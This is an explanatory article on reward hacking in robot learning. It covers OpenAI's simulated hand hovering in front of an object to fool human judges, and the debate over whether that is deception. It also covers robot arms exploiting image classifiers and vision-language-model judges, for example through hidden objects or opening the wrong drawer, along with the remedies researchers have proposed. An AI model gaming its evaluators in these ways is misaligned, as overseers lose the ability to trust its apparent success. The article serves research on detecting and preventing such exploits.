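| Prefer the real grasp 90% of the time and rate hovering no better than a miss | 0 | 2.2 | Any |

With the choices in the second row, judges comparing hovering with grasping are right more often than not, but an inexperienced agent would still earn more reward by hovering. Training could settle on hovering before the agent had practised enough to grasp reliably.

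More comparisons would not necessarily help. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a different failure of the same method, in the video game Pong. When human feedback stopped early in training, the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth without winning or losing a point. The reward model had overestimated the value of situations that nobody had judged, so further judgements could have corrected it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest more feedback when an agent exploits errors in a reward model, but people had already misjudged the gripper, so the new feedback would have to come from judges with a better view.

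The method may even direct questions away from such an exploit. Christiano and colleagues train several reward models and ask people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most. If judges consistently approve of hovering, the predictions about it will tend to agree, and the method will be less likely to select clips of it again. The rate of questions also falls as training goes on, so judges have fewer chances to notice an exploit that appears late.

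*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem mathematically and cites the robot hand as an early example. In its model, the judge sees only part of the situation, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to that belief. Training then favours the policy that looks best to the judge. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0, but both produce the same image, and the judge is 80% sure that the image shows a grasp. The judge then values both at 0.8, overestimating hovering by 0.8 and underestimating the grasp by 0.2.

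Lang and colleagues prove that, when each situation always produces the same image, a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't must have at least one of two faults compared with the policy that is actually best. The first is "deceptive inflation", in which the policy raises its apparent score while making the judge overestimate it more. Hovering is an example. The second is "overjustification", in which the policy gives up real performance to stop the judge underestimating it. A hand would do this if it held the object but kept turning it towards the camera instead of getting on with the task.

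### What the white lines fixed

OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. It reports that this addressed the problem but does not explain how the lines worked. One line might have run across the platform just in front of the object. If the hand hid part of that line, the judge would know that at least part of the hand was nearer the camera than the line.

If the white lines did stop the behaviour, they probably did so by giving the judges a better view, since they would not have made the robot any better at grasping. But OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the change. The animation of the false grasp already includes the lines, so it cannot show the repaired behaviour. The researchers may have replayed the old policy with the lines added, or recorded it before new judgements had changed it. DeepMind's account of the wall sensor, by contrast,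 reports that the agent learned the intended solution after the repair.

The lines also address only mistakes about depth. A hand at the right depth could rest against the object without gripping it and still look convincing. A second camera at the side would make hovering harder to hide, because a hand that covered the object in both views would have to be close to it, but the second view would not show whether the hand had a firm grip.

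Judges could instead approve only clips in which the object leaves the platform. Krakovna and colleagues describe an animation of the episode that shows the object as a yellow ball with a red ball floating above it. The red ball may mark where the hand was supposed to carry the yellow one. If so, the yellow ball's height would have been a simple check. The researchers could also have compared some approved clips with the simulator's contact forces, after making sure those readings were not stuck at zero, as they were in Ant.

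Another approach is to leave the video alone and account for the judges' limited view when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated examples, and it found the best policy in three. But if the gripper's hovering and grasping produce identical images, people's choices contain no information that separates the two, however carefully the software interprets those choices. The judges then need a different image, which the white lines provided.

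### A short account and its retellings

The gripper does not appear in the paper by Christiano and colleagues, although later descriptions often cite that paper for this episode. The robots in the paper walk, swim, reach for a target or balance a pole. Neither the version published at NeurIPS nor the post by Leike and colleagues, which appeared a day before OpenAI's post, includes a grasping task.

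The source is OpenAI's post of 13 June 2017, by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray. Its first-hand account and animation make it better evidence than the tweet about the Roomba. But it covers the episode in a few sentences and does not say how many people judged the clips, how many comparisons they made, how often the agent learned to hover, or how anyone noticed. The method details above come from the paper's other tasks, so the gripper experiment may have differed.

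In their abstract, Dharna and colleagues mention AI "bypassing human oversight on physical manipulation tasks", which apparently refers to this case rather than a second one. They add no new testimony and attribute the failure to the single viewpoint. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) add that the hand had never touched the ball, which OpenAI does not say.

### Did the hand deceive its judges?

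OpenAI says that policies like this one "trick the evaluators", and Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent learned to "fool" the evaluator. The behaviour did mislead people, but these words can also suggest that the agent understood what it was doing. Saying that the hand "pretended" to grasp suggests this even more strongly, because pretending normally involves some idea of how things look to someone else.

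The judges' approval can explain the behaviour even if the agent had no idea of deceiving them. Once random movements had put the hand between the camera and the object, that approval was enough to make the agent go there more often. In the paper's robot tasks, the policy and the reward model received measurements of the robot's state, not the video that people watched. If the gripper experiment worked the same way, the camera's position affected the agent only through people's choices, and the agent learned that one side of the object earned more reward than the others.

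Park and colleagues accept this explanation and still call the behaviour deception. They note that it arose from the structure of the training, and that the agent was not explicitly aware of the evaluator. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. They are concerned with risk, and a person who wrongly believes that a robot has a secure grip is in the same danger whatever the robot understands.

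Biologists have long used the word "deception" in a similar way. A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on research into animal signals. A harmless hoverfly with a wasp's stripes misleads birds, although it presumably has no idea what a bird believes. Its ancestors survived more often because birds avoided them, much as the robot kept hovering its gripper because judges approved of the behavior.

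Other definitions of deception require more. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the standard philosophical definition is intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that the deceiver must privately keep an accurate representation of the truth. The hand might meet that second condition, since its inputs may have included the true positions of the hand and the object. But having those positions doesn't require knowing that someone else is mistaken about them.

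A behavioural test of intent gives a less clear answer, because the result depends on whether "the agent" includes the process that trains it. Under a test from Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, summarised in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), an agent intended an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed. Suppose the judges were certain to believe that the hand held the object, whatever the hand did. If training continued with new comparisons, every clip would look equally good and hovering would lose its advantage, so the test would count the false belief as intended. If training had ended and the reward model was fixed, hovering would still have the higher predicted reward, so the false belief would not count as intended.

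Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes a related distinction for language models. He imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which looks deceitful, but nothing selected the false report because it would mislead someone. Shkolnikov considers the definition used by Park and colleagues useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system behaves as it does. The gripper differs from the coins because training favoured hovering for its effect on the judges, though the resulting policy need not represent that effect.

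OpenAI could have learned more by moving the camera after training. If the hand had still gone to its old position, it would have been following a habit, and the new view would have shown the gap between it and the object. If it had moved into the new line of sight, it would have been responding to the camera, although it could have learned to do so from approval alone if the camera had moved during training. The difference matters less if training continues, because the judges would again reward whatever looked right, and even an agent with no idea that anyone is watching could learn a new false grasp for the new camera.

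## Robots scored by an image classifier or a vision-language model

A robot can also learn to exploit the mistakes of a neural network that replaces human judges. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot arm that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm's reward was an image classifier's estimate of the probability that a camera image showed the finished task. The arm learned to move "in a peculiar way" that raised the estimate to 1.0 without completing the task.

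Singh's account is first-hand and includes a video clip. Singh does not give the number of training runs or images, or say whether the arm was real or simulated. The clip's file name, as linked in *Specification Gaming Examples*, starts with "pr2", the name of a two-armed research robot. The accompanying paper, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), omits the episode and reports experiments on a different robot, a Sawyer arm.

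### How a classifier learns to recognise success

To build a success classifier, a designer collects images of the finished task (goal images) and images of anything else (non-goal images). For each image, the network outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the task is done. Training adjusts the network to make this total as large as possible:

sum of ln(*p*) over the goal images + sum of ln(1 − *p*) over the non-goal images

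A goal image with a *p* of 0.99 adds −0.01 to the total, while one with a *p* of 0.01 adds −4.6, so a confident mistake on a training image lowers the total sharply. Mistakes on other images don't affect the total because those images are not in the sum. The network still outputs a number for them, based on whatever features separated the two sets in training. If the arm is on the left in every non-goal image and on the right in every goal image, the network may learn to rely on the arm's position and ignore the object.

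Singh writes that the non-goal images must therefore cover every part of the space the robot might visit. This is difficult because an arm with seven joints has 10 million poses even if each joint has only ten positions, and the object can be in many places too.

A classifier with a rare error can look very accurate before the robot starts training. Suppose an untrained arm misses in 98.9% of its attempts, pushes the object onto the marker in 1%, and ends up in an odd pose, unlike any training image, in 0.1%. The classifier scores a miss at 0.05, the odd pose at 1.0, and a true push at 0.8, because the object rarely lands exactly as it did in the goal images. If any score above 0.5 counts as a success, the classifier is right 99.9% of the time.

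Suppose each round of training multiplies each outcome's frequency by its reward, then rescales the three frequencies to sum to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Misses | True pushes | Odd pose | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 82.0% | 16.0% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 10.3% | 89.7% | 10.3% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but its accuracy falls because the arm increasingly produces the one kind of image the classifier gets wrong. The true success rate rises sharply before it falls, so a researcher who stopped after three rounds might not notice a problem.

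If a true push also scored 1.0, the odd pose would have no advantage in this example, and true pushes would stay ten times as common. In practice the pose may be easier to repeat, since it depends only on the arm, while a push also depends on how the object slides.

### Adding the robot's own images as negatives

Singh's remedy starts with VICE (variational inverse control with events), which uses the robot to find the missing non-goal images. The designer supplies only goal images. The program starts with a random classifier and a random policy. It trains the policy to raise the classifier's estimate, then retrains the classifier to distinguish the goal images from the robot's latest images, all of which it labels as non-goal. It repeats these two steps until the classifier can no longer tell the two sets apart.

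Labelling everything the robot does as failure seems wrong, because some of its attempts may succeed. It can still work, because the finished task also appears among the goal images. With equal numbers of goal images and robot images, the ideal classifier's output for an image *x* is

*p*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) / (*g*(*x*) + *a*(*x*))

where *g*(*x*) is how common the image is among the goal images and *a*(*x*) is how common it is among the robot's. The odd pose never appears among the goal images, so its *p* drops to 0 once the robot has visited it. An image of the finished task that is ten times as common among the goal images as among the robot's gets about 0.91. If the robot's images come to match the goal images exactly, every image gets 0.5, and the robot has nothing further to gain.

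According to Singh, VICE needs thousands of goal images, which is a burden on the user. The full method, VICE-RAQ, starts with about 80 and occasionally asks a person to label an image from the robot's recent experience as a success or a failure. The program uses the classifier's estimates to choose which image to ask about. Questions about high-scoring images are especially useful, because an exploit has to score well for the robot to learn to repeat it.

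*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* tested VICE-RAQ on three tasks with a real robot arm: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf. According to Singh, the mug task took 25 questions and slightly over an hour of training, while the other two took up to 75 questions and less than four hours. The success rate on all three tasks was 100% with VICE-RAQ and 0% with an ordinary classifier.

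Singh's clip of the green object is the evidence of exploitation. The 0% result does not show that the robot exploited the ordinary classifier on these tasks, because a reward too weak or noisy to learn from could also produce that result.

The cloth task also included a reward based only on the distance between the gripper and its final position, without images. The gripper moved straight to that position and failed to drape the cloth. As with the line sensor on Vamplew's Lego robot, the measurement was accurate but didn't show whether the robot had done the task.

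The remedy leaves several problems. The robot has to perform an exploit before the program can label it as a failure, and the exploit could damage something. If the designer stops updating the classifier after training and the robot keeps learning, any exploit it discovers later will go uncorrected. The goal images may share an accidental feature, such as the arm's position, and the robot may learn to reproduce it. The person answering the questions sees only what the camera shows, so they could mislabel a hand hovering in front of an object, as happened with OpenAI's gripper.

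### Judges that need no training for the task

More recent experiments often use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture or video. The designer describes the task in words and asks the model whether the robot has done it. This avoids the need to collect goal images, but the robot can still exploit errors in the model's answers.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg using only rewards from such a model. In five training runs, the reward rose but the arm never completed the task. The model tended to report success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

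The researchers measured this error on a second task, in which an arm had to put a can in its place. They cut three successful demonstrations into clips that ended at different moments, so most clips showed an unfinished task. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, correctly classified every clip of a completed task but also classified 26.1% of the unfinished ones as successful.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the wording of the question. Another vision-language model looks at some of the mistakes and proposes a new description of the task. The program keeps the new wording if it improves this score:

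score = share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

After 100 rounds, the best wording for the can task reduced false positives to 0%, but the model now recognised only 68.8% of completed tasks. The score rose from 0.749 to 1.007. A judge that always answered "no" would score 1.000, so the program can easily get stuck on a useless wording. The researchers therefore repeated the search ten times from different starting points and kept the best result.

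Accepting many missed successes to avoid false positives makes sense for training, because a robot that misses a reward can still earn it on another attempt, while a repeatable false positive lets it collect reward without doing the task. When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, the new wording led to a 20% higher success rate than the original wording after about 100 episodes, and matched a success test that the researchers had written by hand.

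The 0% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because all the unfinished clips came from successful demonstrations, so none shows a strange pose that a learning robot might discover. Singh's classifier had the same gap in its non-goal images. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the wording could overfit to the few demonstrations if the visual conditions change.

*VLAW* (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if its judge model gave the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 attempts that the researchers had labelled by hand, this produced far fewer false positives than asking the model for a plain yes or no.

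### Hidden objects and near misses

Some robots have exploited scoring models that could not reliably distinguish an object in the gripper from one behind it or merely close to it. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared several vision-language models as the only source of reward on 40 tasks, in four simulated test suites and on a real robot. Each robot started with random movements and had no demonstrations. While the robot worked, the model estimated its progress from video.

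With GPT-5 as the judge, robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 tasks, and with Gemini-3-Pro on 5. Newer models have since superseded both. Schroeder and colleagues compared the judge's estimates of progress with the robot's actual progress, and found that in most failures with these judges, the estimate was high but the robot had little true success. They report that the models often mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. Robots learned to position the camera or the objects to produce such mistakes. One of the robot's two cameras was on its wrist, so moving the arm also changed the view.

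The researchers then trained their own judge, SOLE-R1, to describe what had changed in the video before estimating progress. Robots using it reached 50% on 24 tasks. A review of 100 attempts by hand sorted the failures by their main cause:

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Judge missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
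| Object's state was unclear from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Judge relied on a promising appearance, such as closeness | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

SOLE-R1's failures mostly came from a reward that was too low or too flat to learn from. A robot might hover near an object or tap a handle repeatedly while its reward stayed low. This is safer than confidently rewarding a false success, but the robot still doesn't learn the task. SOLE-R1's developers made the comparison and sorted the failures themselves, and the real-robot experiments used one training run per task.

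One of their tests bears directly on Singh's explanation. SOLE-R1's training videos included poor attempts, which the researchers made by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations. When they trained a version on expert videos, with only some reversed footage to represent setbacks, robots exploited that version much more often, by hovering near the target or hiding their failure from the camera. Removing the written descriptions instead made the reward flatter and noisier, and the robots learned less.

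*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, describes a reward model that robots did not seem to exploit. The researchers trained it on more than a million videos, including many failed attempts. They also trained it to score videos paired with the wrong instructions as showing no progress. They then used it to improve a real robot arm that initially succeeded in 20% of its attempts to move a particular bowl.

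One experiment trained a robot arm using either Robometer or RoboReward, an earlier reward model that scores attempts from 1 to 5. Each model also determined when the task was finished, which ended the attempt. During about 40 minutes of training, Robometer labeled 18 attempts as successes, all correctly. RoboReward labeled 51 as successes, but 45 of these were false, often because the arm had moved the wrong object. In 20 test attempts each, the arm's final success rate was 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward.

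The arm improved considerably under RoboReward even though 88% of the successes RoboReward reported were false. It did not improve in a longer task, where it had to put a toy ear of corn in a pot before moving on to a second step. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot. After training, the arm often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, the success rate reached 70%.

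*RoboReward* (2026) had already documented this kind of error in another judge, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. It gave 5 out of 5 to an arm that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to put it, and only 2 out of 5 to an arm that had opened a drawer as instructed.

### The wrong drawer

Seven months after Robometer's publication, another group (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *CriticHack*) found a task on which robots did exploit it. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but it sometimes pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open. The researchers counted the actual outcomes using the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, and compared training on Robometer's score with training on the simulator's own measure of task completion.

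| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the simulated arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Both rates rose in all five training runs with Robometer. On a real arm, which ran the trained policies without further learning, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The 14.2-point gap between the two trained results is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. With 120 attempts per condition, the 95% interval is about 4 to 25 points.

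Both drawers were in plain view. Robometer detected that a drawer was opening but not whether it was the one in the instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

A designer could easily miss the problem, because success was rising and Robometer looked accurate. A common measure of a judge's accuracy, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's was 0.850 on the untrained arm's attempts, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. But when the failures were all wrong-drawer attempts, it was only 0.539. These made up 17% of the failures, and the rest were mostly attempts that achieved little and were easy to recognise:

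0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer attempt had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

Luo and colleagues explain the rise in both outcomes with a formula for training that rewards a high score but penalises large departures from the original policy. The ideal result is

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(*r* / *β*)

where *r* is the judge's score and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above that of the attempts it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61, just below the successes at 0.64 but far above the overall average of 0.32. Treating every attempt as scoring the average for its type, and setting *β* to 0.5, the formula raises successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. A false positive therefore does not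 have to outscore a real success to become more common. It only has to outscore the ordinary failures that it replaces.

When training is less restrained, the highest-scoring behaviour can take over completely. In one version of the experiment, training was limited to selecting among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that steered the arm. In both runs with one training algorithm, wrong-drawer failures increased and the true success rate fell, as in the later rows of the odd-pose table.

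Robometer did not cause this problem in every arrangement. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block while ignoring a similar cube nearby. The arm chose between the cubes mostly by position, and Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. When the wrong cube was in that position, the share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, it fell from 18% to 0%. It also fell to zero in a third arrangement, where the arm trained with both a similar cube and a blue one. The researchers had predicted all three results before training.

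This helps explain why Liang and colleagues saw no false positives. They tested Robometer on a different scene, and its errors depend on which objects are present and where. On the drawer task, the success test that made no mistakes with the bowl accepted 89% of wrong-drawer attempts and only 73% of real successes.

### Checking a judge before training

Luo and colleagues derive a test from their explanation. A designer runs the untrained robot, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and has the judge score them all. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The test takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and a person can label them from video. Its predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although they made two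 of them after training.

The test works only if someone has thought of the right category of failure and the untrained robot fails in that way at least occasionally. A pose that appears once in 1,000 attempts, as in the earlier example, would probably not appear in 120.

The researchers also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position, redraws the images and sends them to the same judge. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then appears beside a closed or barely open one, and the average score for such attempts falls from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on the new scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, incorrect stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

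Redrawing the images without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any unmentioned object moved did not help either, because the arm often nudged the other drawers while opening the right one.

The repair requires a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also worked on the real arm, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts. The repair removes only the reward for moving the wrong object. If a gripper hovered in front of the right object, or an arm reached a pose like the one in Singh's clip, the program would leave it in place and the judge would receive the same misleading image.
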